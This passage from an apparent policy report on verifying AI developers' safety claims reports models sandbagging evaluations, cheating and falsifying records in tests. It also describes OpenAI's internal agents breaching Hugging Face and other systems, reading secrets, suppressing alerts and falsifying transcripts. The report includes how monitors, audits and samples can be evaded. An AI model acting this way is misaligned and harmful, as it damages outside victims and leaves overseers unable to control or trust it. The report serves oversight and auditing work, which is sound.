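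That zero is reassuring for tests that measure only what a model can do, but less so when the model has a reason to do badly. In one alignment test, the researchers told the model that a high score would prevent its deployment. It underperformed on purpose in 1.7% of cases at the end of that stretch of training, and in 10.8% of cases by the time OpenAI released it.

Studies from 2026 found that *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell tests from real use, is widespread among models. These studies often report AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge material from 13 benchmarks, and they scored above 0.75. It also cites earlier work in which the best score was 0.95 on tasks where a model acts as an agent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language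 Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of six openly available models, with an AUROC above 0.7 for all six. A model can therefore represent the difference internally without writing anything about it, so a verifier who reads only the written reasoning will miss some cases.

A model that recognises a test won't necessarily act on that knowledge. OpenAI describes an experiment in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform. The model's reasoning showed at least moderate signs of awareness in 52% of cases, compared with none without that reason, yet it still answered almost every question correctly. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to serve long-term goals. But OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected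 when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring.

Passing a test can be much weaker evidence of safety if an unsafe model can recognise the test. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is safe. A safe model always passes a certain behaviour test, and an unsafe one fails 90% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test. If an unsafe model never recognises the test, a pass raises the verifier's confidence that the model is safe to 91%. If an unsafe model recognises the test 80% of the time and then behaves well, it passes 82% of the time, and a pass raises the verifier's confidence only to 55%. The verifier can't observe the 80% directly and has to estimate it.

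A model may consider oversight or grading without mentioning it in its written reasoning. In one test that gave o3 a reason to falsify records, it did so in 95.2% of cases at the end of the stretch of training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, and in 0.7% by release. The share of cases in which it reasoned about oversight or grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7% over the same period. The model may have learned to be honest, or to keep those thoughts out of its written reasoning. The researchers were still looking for a way to tell which.

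A failed test remains strong evidence, because a model that misbehaves when it may know it is being watched will probably also misbehave in private. This led METR to be somewhat reassured by how obvious GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was, since it suggested that OpenAI could also detect worse behaviour. If future models showed far less cheating, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it.

### What reruns and shared protocols can settle

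Supporters of testing can reply that much of this disagreement arises because the field is immature, and that common methods will reduce it. The International Network's guidance is a step toward such methods. If developers recorded the model version, every setting and the full transcripts, as it recommends, another team could repeat the test. The Frontier Model Forum says that replication often reveals problems such as setup errors, biased scoring, or results that change when a question is worded slightly differently.

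Reruns are good at catching invented results and mistakes, but chance limits their precision. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each of 200 tasks, one attempt at each could produce a score anywhere from about 15% to 25%. If an agreement sets its threshold at 20%, two properly conducted runs could fall on opposite sides of it. A verifier that reruns a random tenth of the tasks should expect the model to solve between one and seven of the 20. That is enough to expose a developer that claimed its model solved none of the 200, but not one that understated the score by a few percentage points. Ten attempts at each task would narrow the range to about 18–22%, but would take ten times as much computing.

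Secrecy also limits who can run the test again. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends disclosing enough for other evaluators to replicate a test where feasible. But the most sensitive tests contain information about weapons or methods of attack. UK AISI, the British institute that ran the cyberattack test, summarises the Canadian advice as allowing evaluators to withhold such details. Published questions could also end up in the next model's training data, and the model could then score well from memory. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies give their private tests to a third party, which would run them on many companies' models and share only the results. Rivals could then compare scores without seeing the questions, provided they all trust the third party.

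Verifiers who share a protocol can also agree and still be wrong. If everyone counts cheating as failure, the dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol disappears, but nobody has learned more about what the model can do. The existing guidance covers automated tests, mainly of ability. It excludes tests of safeguards, of how a model tends to behave, and of how much it helps people carry out a task. For tests of AI agents on long tasks, it refers evaluators to other documents. Much of the danger lies in these areas, and experts disagree most about them.

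Rerunning tests helps least with evaluation awareness, because a model that recognised a test once will probably recognise it again. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, or compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary use. Only the developer has those records for models it uses internally. METR credits OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal use with finding incidents that the company then shared. METR argues that pre-release testing cannot rule out that a model has learned to evade monitoring, and that ruling this out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

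## How to check safeguards and security

A developer can keep its promises and still release a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards stop people from using those abilities and its security stops anyone from stealing the weights. A verifier can confirm some of these measures by inspecting them, but for others it has to attack the defences itself or study how they performed over months.

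### Existence, coverage and strength

Take a filter that should block requests for help with biological weapons. The verifier needs three separate answers about it:

| Question | Evidence | How a "yes" can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does the filter exist? | The code, the settings and a live demonstration | The developer may use it in only some products |
| Does it run on all the traffic it should? | The number of requests each model served, compared with the number of decisions the filter recorded | The list of products and internal tools may be incomplete |
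| Does it work under pressure? | Attacks by skilled testers | Real attackers may have more skill or more time |

Existence is easy to confirm. An inspector can watch an engineer send a forbidden request and see the filter stop it.

A filter's coverage often matters more than its quality. A filter that stops 99% of the dangerous requests it checks, but covers only 90% of traffic, stops about 89% of all dangerous requests. Cutting its miss rate tenfold raises that figure to only 90%, while extending the original filter to all traffic raises it to 99%. These figures assume that dangerous requests are spread evenly across traffic. An attacker who knows about the uncovered 10% will send every request through it, and the filter will stop none of them.

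A verifier can measure coverage by comparing the number of requests with the number of filter decisions and asking about any difference. It can also check the number of requests against computing records, because every answer uses some compute.

Privacy makes safeguards harder to check. Some business customers want zero data retention, where the developer keeps no copy of what they send or receive. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Such a system can extend monitoring to customers who would otherwise escape it. But a verifier couldn't review old conversations to see whether the monitor had judged them correctly, so it would have to test the monitor with its own cases.

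A verifier needs an argument as well as a test to judge whether safeguards are strong enough. Stelling and colleagues score safety frameworks partly on whether a company shows in advance that its safeguards will be strong enough for the dangers it has defined. xAI scored 10% on this criterion. The company promised to "continually evaluate and improve robustness" against attacks and said it might give vetted outside testers unredacted documents, but it didn't explain how it measures robustness or when it brings in the testers.

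The result of red-teaming also depends on who does it. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) points out that repeating an exercise doesn't necessarily widen its coverage if the company assembles the team in the same way. It also reports a criticism that red-teaming can become "security theater", which reassures the public without making anyone safer.

A verifier can use a method ecologists use to count animals to estimate how many ways past a safeguard two teams have both missed. Suppose one team finds 20, another finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's 20, so its 15 are probably about a quarter of the total, which makes the total about 60. Together the teams found 30, so about 30 remain. But if similar training led the teams to share 12 findings, the same calculation would give a total of 25, with only two left to find, even if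 the true total were still 60. The verifier should therefore choose the second team itself and pick people who work differently from the developer's testers.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that changes to a model, the software around it or users' behaviour can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that a finding expire automatically if any of its conditions changes.

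### Models that the public never uses

Tests of a public product do not cover internal deployment, which is the developer's own use of its models. Developers often run models internally with fewer safeguards to measure their full abilities, and these models may have access to source code, passwords and systems that the public can't reach.

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In its technical report, OpenAI says that the agents lacked the safeguards of its public products. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used. After the attack, the company measured how often its models broke into computer systems outside their assigned task. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT.

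That figure comes from OpenAI's preliminary experiments. If it is roughly right, someone testing the public product in July would have seen a model that almost never behaved this way, while about 700 agents inside the company were attacking Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

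A safeguard can exist without covering the dangerous cases. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of some of its models, but mainly when staff used them for coding, rather than during training and evaluation. If a verifier had asked in June whether OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning, the company could truthfully have said yes.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its detection methods after studying this attack, and a known attack is easier to catch than a new one.

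OpenAI now aims to monitor every workload in which a model has access to tools. A verifier could check this by listing those workloads and counting how many have a monitor. Computing records would help find any that the company left out. Laws may not require such a check. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work in the breach.

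### Security levels

Security is harder to verify than a filter because the developer is claiming that attackers have no route to the weights. Compute accounting with a 6% error still limits the size of a secret training run, but a developer that leaves 6% of the routes to its weights unprotected could lose the whole model through any one of them.

Proving that a system is secure can make it easier to attack, because the developer would have to show the verifier its network plans, its list of people with access, the results of past break-in tests and any flaws it hasn't yet repaired. A rival or a foreign government could use the same documents to plan an attack, so even an honest auditor who holds them becomes a target.

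Companies can be more precise about their security without giving away details by naming the attacker it should withstand. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND did this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which defines five security levels. Each level assumes a stronger attacker than the one before:

| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
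| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for opportunities | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable of those agencies in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Later documents use the same approach. In 2025, Google DeepMind linked the danger thresholds in its safety framework to RAND's levels. The EU's code of practice has companies name the attackers that their security should withstand, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. Anthropic's security standard also names attackers, so outsiders could tell when the company narrowed the list.

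A verifier could check a claim of SL3 security against the measures that RAND recommends for that level. This would show that the defences are in place, but not that they work well together. The verifier could also hire a team to try to break in, with resources similar to those of the attackers SL3 is meant to stop. A successful break-in would disprove the claim, but a failed one would show only that this team found no way in with its budget and under the agreed rules. Break-in tests become impractical at the top of the scale, because nobody will spend $1 billion on one and a lawful test can't include threatening an employee's family. RAND judged that reaching SL5 would take years and help from national security agencies, so few verifiers would be competent to confirm that a developer had reached it.

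RAND's levels also mainly concern people who want to steal the weights, whereas OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test and were already inside its systems. They began exchanging messages through an internal service that OpenAI had allowed them to use. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets stored in the company's own systems, including credentials for the sensors of a security monitoring tool. OpenAI concluded that organisations should no longer assume a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. A security commitment should therefore state what the developer's own models can reach, as well as which thieves the developer can keep out.

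Some security promises can be expressed as numbers. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, and no more than 10 gigabytes a day can leave the system that holds them. A thief would need 200 days to copy the weights, which gives the developer time to notice. Anthropic announced a control of this kind in May 2025. A verifier could test it by trying to send out more data than the limit allows, though this would reveal little about the company's other defences. But the limit works only if it covers every route out of the system, and developers don't always know all the routes. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that machines in its hacking tests, which should have been offline, were connected to the internet. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that ran the tests, had known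 about the connection.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 attest

Companies often answer questions about security by citing an ISO 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. Both schemes were made for organisations that handle sensitive information in general, not for AI developers specifically.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An accredited body audits the organisation's policies, risk assessments and internal reviews, then issues a certificate that lasts three years, with shorter audits in between. The certificate shows that the organisation has a system for finding its security risks and deciding what to do about them, but not that those decisions would stop a particular attacker. The organisation explains which of the standard's 93 listed controls it has left out. It also defines which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a certificate for a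 company's customer service may exclude the computers on which it trains its models.

SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The company describes its system and controls, and an independent accounting firm gives an opinion on whether the controls meet the AICPA's criteria. A Type 1 report covers whether the company's controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, typically three to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures. Companies usually show these reports only to customers and others who agree to keep them confidential.

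Neither scheme assigns a security level in RAND's sense. A company could receive a clean SOC 2 report with defences that would stop a lone hacker but not a criminal group. Desai describes a newer scheme that combines SOC 2 with a certification called AIUC-1, which includes technical tests of AI agents and repeats them every quarter. This would be an improvement, but quarterly tests can be too far apart to catch a problem like OpenAI's. Its agents left their first request for help on 12 May and breached Hugging Face 60 days later, so an auditor who visited on 1 May and again on 1 August would have missed both events.

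### Design and operation

Safety agreements should borrow SOC 2's distinction between a control's design, meaning what it would achieve if everyone followed it, and its operation, meaning whether it worked day after day. Suppose a developer requires two people to approve every copy of a model's weights. To check the design, a verifier asks whether the rule covers backups and whether one manager could pressure both approvers. To check the operation, the verifier needs a record of every copy made during the year, with both approvals for each.

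OpenAI's incident shows how a control can appear to operate correctly and still fail. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity in the research environment. They traced it to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using an internal service to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. An auditor reviewing the case the next day could have recorded that the alert had worked and that staff had responded promptly and documented their decision. But the decision was wrong, and OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

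The company's next response would also have looked good on paper. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had disabled the service, staff opened a security incident, took the service offline and withdrew the agents' access. The next day OpenAI put a rebuilt version online with new protections and reported the flaw to the supplier. It restarted the evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July. A verifier would have had to attack the rebuilt service to find out whether the repair worked.

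OpenAI has since adopted a rule that makes the same decision easier to check. If staff receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Because alerts are timed and pauses leave a trace, an auditor can look for cases in which staff neither ruled out the danger nor stopped, instead of second-guessing the experts as the old arrangement would have required.

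Records of a control's operation are useful only if nobody has tampered with them, and the models themselves can now tamper with them. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the state's complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If so, a month without alerts could mean that nothing happened or that the monitor wasn't running. A verifier should therefore ask for a continuous record of when the monitor was working, stored where the models can't reach it.

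Falsified transcripts are a related problem. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the outside investigators evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records, but nobody has publicly reconciled them. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside the scope of its investigation.

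### What a sample can miss

Auditors rarely examine every record, so they check a sample. Suppose a developer has granted 10,000 access permissions, each of which lets a person or program use some part of its systems. The auditor picks 60 at random and compares each with the reason for granting it. If a share f of the permissions is faulty, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one faulty permission is approximately

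1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The approximation works well when the sample is a small part of the total, as it is here. For a sample of 60, the results are:

| Faulty permissions out of 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 60 contains one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 95% | About 60 |
| 100 (1%) | 45% | About 300 |
| 10 (0.1%) | 6% | About 2,600 |
| 1 (0.01%) | 0.6% | 9,500 |

An auditor who finds nothing wrong in 60 permissions can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% are faulty, so almost 500 could still be faulty. That may be good enough for expense claims, where a few errors cost little, but it is much less reassuring for model weights, because one faulty permission may be enough for a theft. Random samples suit chip inventories better, since a cheat would need thousands of chips.

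The auditor can avoid some of this difficulty by checking every permission instead of a sample. Permissions are digital records, so a program can compare all 10,000 with the list of approvals. This would catch every permission that nobody approved, but not one that somebody approved unwisely. A person could also examine each permission that gives access to the weights, since there may be only 200 of these. But an attacker may be able to reach the weights by combining several harmless-looking permissions that aren't among the 200.

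Several layers of defence make a single fault less dangerous. Suppose a thief has to get past three controls, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the thief succeeds 0.1% of the time. If all three controls fail together because they depend on the same internal service, the thief succeeds 10% of the time. After its own incident, OpenAI recommended overlapping, independent controls, on the assumption that none is fully reliable. A verifier should therefore check for anything that could make the controls fail together.

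### How the failures of 2026 came to light

The incidents of 2026 show how developers' failures get discovered, and how long it takes for anyone to hear of them.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal | Anthropic's hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised access | 11 July | 18 June | April, for the earliest of three cases |
| How it came to light | Hugging Face detected the attack; OpenAI linked it to its agents after an internal alert | OpenAI reviewed old records in August | Anthropic reviewed old records on 24 July |
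| Had the victim noticed? | Yes | No | No, for the two victims Anthropic had reached by 31 July |
| Developer told the victim | 20 July | 10 September | 27 July |
| Delay | 9 days | 12 weeks | About three months or more, for the earliest case |

Hugging Face is the only one of these victims known to have noticed by itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It also ended the attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, because it didn't yet know that its own agents were the attackers.

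The two companies connected the breach to OpenAI's models by comparing evidence. Among its agents' files, OpenAI found login credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face had found the address of an OpenAI system in its own investigation. OpenAI might eventually have worked out what had happened without help, since its monitoring raised a separate alert on 19 July. It named its models publicly on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Verifiers of process standards usually lack independent evidence like Hugging Face's records.

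Victims provided no such trace in the other cases. Anthropic began to look only after OpenAI's announcement, and *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that it found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company hadn't reported it. A verifier therefore can't conclude from a lack of complaints that a developer's agents are under control.

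OpenAI was also slow to disclose the breach after discovering it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents from the Australian parliament to show that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff found the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had learned to inform people even with partial information.

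Drafters could prevent much of this delay by specifying a deadline and a person to notify. But if the deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, the developer has no reason to look for incidents. An agreement should therefore also oblige developers to search their records, and let the verifier check how well they search.

Outsiders can't simply repeat the search, because there is too much to read. Information Age reports that OpenAI was using around 7,000 dedicated chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, to review about 50 petabytes of data. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), the review covers tests going back to November 2025. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.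 OpenAI gave them a more complete set after they pointed out gaps in an earlier one. They didn't investigate how the agents under study had behaved earlier in training, the break-in to OpenAI's own systems or the company's planned repairs. They could explain much of what those agents did, but couldn't tell whether OpenAI's new defences would stop them.

A verifier could test the search for incidents by planting, say, 60 realistic records of agents breaking the rules, without telling the monitoring staff, and counting how many they find. If they find all 60, the verifier can be 95% confident that the monitoring catches at least 95% of incidents like those. The result is only weak evidence of how well it catches behaviour that nobody thought to plant. OpenAI is already adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work, and a verifier could supply some of its own.

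Some evidence suggests that detection has improved. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that it told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 12 weeks, but the 48-hour figure covers only an incident that the monitor caught.

California is already using OpenAI's own count of incidents against it in a lawsuit. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the state's allegations. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out over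 a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal for companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. This would make the labs' counts easier to compare.

OpenAI has agreed to outside tests of the safeguards that failed in July. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess the company's monitoring, with a focus on its largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research will examine whether selected models, some unreleased, could work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect them doing so. These assessments, unlike METR's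 investigation in the summer, concern whether the safeguards would work next time.

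## How to check safety culture

An alert achieves little if the person who reads it is afraid to stop the work. Whether staff will report a rushed test or a weak safeguard, and whether managers will accept the delay, depends on the company's safety culture. Culture is hard to put into a checkable rule, but it leaves evidence, and the nuclear industry has been working out how to collect it since the early 1990s.

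### What assessors look for

The best place to start is how a company handles concerns its employees raise. According to ISHN's *Defining a safety conscious work environment*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects the country's nuclear power plants, wants employers to encourage staff to raise concerns. It also wants employers to review each concern promptly, rank it by its potential effect on safety, resolve it, and report back to the person who raised it. Each step can leave a dated record. An AI developer that kept such records could show a verifier how many concerns its staff raised last year, how long each one waited for an answer, and how many led to changes.

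As with incident counts, a low number of reported concerns isn't necessarily a good sign, because staff may be afraid to speak up. A verifier that treated a low count as a good result would reward companies for discouraging complaints.

The verifier should also check whether concerns about a model reach somebody who can stop a release and doesn't depend on its success. If concerns go only to the manager responsible for launching the model, that manager has a reason to play them down.

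The verifier can compare planned release dates with actual ones and ask the reason for each change, to find out whether concerns ever delay a release. Suppose well-founded concerns ought to delay one release in ten. A developer that listens to its staff then has a 12% chance of making 20 releases without a delay, so a record with no delays is suspicious but doesn't prove that the developer ignores concerns.

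Finally, assessors look at how much staff, time and compute the safety teams get. Compute is the easiest to check, because the records that support a compute cap can also show how many chip-hours each team used. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see compute allocation, along with governance records and staff interviews. A company could inflate its figure by relabelling other work as safety research, because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, improves both safety and the product. The verifier should therefore also ask how much compute the safety teams requested and received, and whether the company took any back for a launch.

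### The reactor head at Davis-Besse

Nuclear power has the most developed practice for assessing culture, largely because of a near-accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, describes how cooling water containing boric acid leaked through cracked tubes in the reactor vessel head, the steel lid of the vessel that holds the nuclear fuel. In March 2002, the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, found that the acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the 15-centimetre steel, leaving only a thin lining that was not designed to hold the pressure. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted another two to 13 months.

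The NRC had full-time inspectors at the plant throughout the corrosion, which lasted at least four years. They knew about acid deposits on the lid and air monitors clogged with acid, but didn't realise what these signs meant and didn't fully report them. The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a good performer in those years, so it did fewer inspections and asked fewer questions.

The company's schedule also affected the inspection date. In August 2001, after staff at another plant found dangerous cracks, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy asked to wait until the end of March 2002, when it already planned to shut down for refuelling. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant, then compromised on mid-February.

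An NRC task force blamed the regulator and the industry for failing to follow up on earlier experience. It also found that the owner had failed to make sure safety issues got appropriate attention, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of its findings. The trade magazine EHS Today took the report as evidence that the plant lacked a safety culture. That judgment came after the corrosion was discovered, and it is easier to find a bad culture at a plant that has just had a near-disaster. A culture assessment in 2000 might not have caught the corrosion, although it might have led the NRC to look harder at a plant it considered safe.

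FirstEnergy replaced the plant's management and spent about $640 million on the shutdown and restart preparations. The reactor restarted in 2004, but the NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that the company had fixed its organisational problems. By then the agency had reviewed 20 independent assessments of the plant. An AI developer could release many generations of models in seven years.

The NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement*, issued in June 2011, defines nuclear safety culture as the values and behaviours that result when leaders and staff together commit to putting safety above competing goals. It matters most when safety conflicts with production, schedule or cost. The NRC's *Outreach and Education Materials* explain the nine traits of a good safety culture:

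- leaders' safety values and actions
- work processes
- a questioning attitude
- identifying and resolving problems
- an environment for raising concerns
- effective communication about safety
- a respectful work environment
- continuous learning
- personal accountability

The NRC says its safety culture statement isn't a regulation and leaves companies to decide how to apply it. So even in the industry with the most experience, the regulator describes a good culture but doesn't legally require one.

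### Five methods, and how they fail

As part of its plan to restart Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy commissioned an outside evaluation, Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003). The consultants used five methods so they could check the results of each against the others.

| Method | What the consultants did | What they found |
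|---|---|---|
| Documents | Read policies, earlier investigations and organisation charts | Safety had a clear written priority, but the safety culture policy contradicted related documents |
| Interviews | Spoke to 88 people for about an hour each | Staff still heard that they should work quickly, or less thoroughly than they wanted |
| Rating scales | Asked each interviewee to rate four aspects of the organisation, such as training or communication | About 330 ratings, which turned opinions into numbers |
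| Observation | Watched over 50 meetings, shift handovers and other activities | Junior staff seldom challenged assumptions in front of senior managers, and people exchanged more information when those managers were absent |
| Survey | Got answers from 661 of 830 employees | High overall scores for attention to safety, but significantly higher among managers than among other staff |

The consultants concluded that none of the five characteristics they were looking for was clearly evident yet, but a verifier who had only the overall survey score would have thought the culture was good. The gap between managers and staff was more informative than the overall score, because the same survey didn't usually find such a gap at other nuclear plants.

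A confidential survey lets people admit things they wouldn't tell a manager. It works less well in a small team, where a manager can guess who wrote what. People who are afraid may also not answer. At Davis-Besse, 169 employees didn't respond. If 10% of those who answered and half of those who didn't had been afraid to raise concerns, the true figure would have been 18%. Managers can also improve the score without changing anything else by telling staff that their bonuses or the plant's future depend on it.

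Surveys lose value if no one acts on the results. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC and Safety Culture* reports that when the NRC's inspector general surveyed the agency's culture in 2009, members of a focus group expected the survey to have little or no effect. Employees who expect this have less reason to answer carefully next time.

In an interview, the assessor can ask for examples and compare what people at different levels say about the same event. The company can interfere by choosing or coaching the interviewees, or by having a lawyer attend. Missing interviews can matter even when nobody is hiding anything. At Davis-Besse, the consultants asked for 96 interviews and couldn't arrange eight, six of them with people in operations. Recent events at an AI developer also affect how freely its staff talk, and OpenAI's staff may be more guarded since it dismissed three safety researchers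 in October 2026.

Meeting records show who attended, what they decided and when, but not what people kept to themselves. If junior staff stayed quiet, the minutes would suggest that everyone agreed. Once staff know that an auditor will read the minutes, they may have the difficult conversations elsewhere. An assessor who sits in on meetings can see who goes quiet, but people may behave differently with the assessor there.

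Tracing one past concern to its outcome is slower but harder to fake. The assessor finds out who raised it, who reviewed it, what they decided, and whether the work changed, then asks the person who raised it whether the record is accurate. At Davis-Besse, an assessor could have asked where the acid in the deposits was coming from, because FirstEnergy had not correctly identified the source. At OpenAI, an assessor could start with employees' worries about rushed security testing and ask who received each warning, what they replied, and whether anyone postponed a test.

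A company could defeat this method by offering a concern it handled well, so the assessor should choose the cases. If a company mishandled 20 of the 200 concerns it logged last year, tracing ten at random would turn up at least one of them about two-thirds of the time. To find concerns that were never logged, the assessor would have to start from incidents, resignations or old messages and work back to see whether anyone had given a warning.

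### Whether surveys predict accidents

The Davis-Besse case gives little reason to think a survey score can predict serious accidents. The consultants noted that the plant's industrial safety record, which covers ordinary workplace accidents, was among the best in the US nuclear industry. A survey that predicted workplace accidents well might still have missed the corroding lid. An AI developer could similarly be good at preventing minor security mistakes but bad at questioning a launch date.

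Serious accidents are also too rare to test the surveys against. GAO called Davis-Besse the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Suppose a survey identifies the quarter of plants with the worst culture, and these plants are three times as likely as the others to have a serious event. They would have half of all the events instead of a quarter. If one such event happens every 20 years, researchers would need many decades to tell whether the survey works. Frontier AI has fewer companies and a much shorter history. Its methods also change faster, so results from a few years ago may not apply to the same company today.

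A culture assessment is more useful for deciding what to inspect next than for estimating the chance of an accident. If most engineers in one team think managers ignore their warnings, a verifier has good reason to examine that team's tests first, even if nobody knows how much the finding raises that chance.

### California's case against OpenAI

In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made OpenAI's safety culture part of a lawsuit he filed in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He was the first state official to sue specifically over the cyberattacks, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and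 accountability". It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain its models.

Bonta has described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. The figure is based on OpenAI's own count of the times it lost control of its agents, and IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The incidents don't show much about culture, because a company can lose control of an agent even if its staff raise concerns freely and its managers listen. The complaint also says that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped before the Hugging Face attack. That would support the claim about culture if staff recognised the signs and managers ignored them, but if nobody recognised them, the problem may have been poor monitoring. Internal messages could show which happened, but the public hasn't seen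 most of them.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company takes misalignment seriously. He said that since the attack it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI would continue to engage constructively with Bonta's office. But according to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

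California claims that OpenAI's business practices were unfair and misleading, and that its unsafe testing created a public nuisance. The state blames both on OpenAI's safety culture, but it has no law against a bad safety culture, so it could win without the judge deciding what that culture was like. The state wants a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000, though a court might count violations differently. The state's demands that OpenAI change how it tests models and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct could matter more.

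*California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reports that Bonta, in his newsletter of 22 November, accused OpenAI of disregarding red flags. The case is at an early stage, and no ruling had been reported by that date.

### What a court can compel

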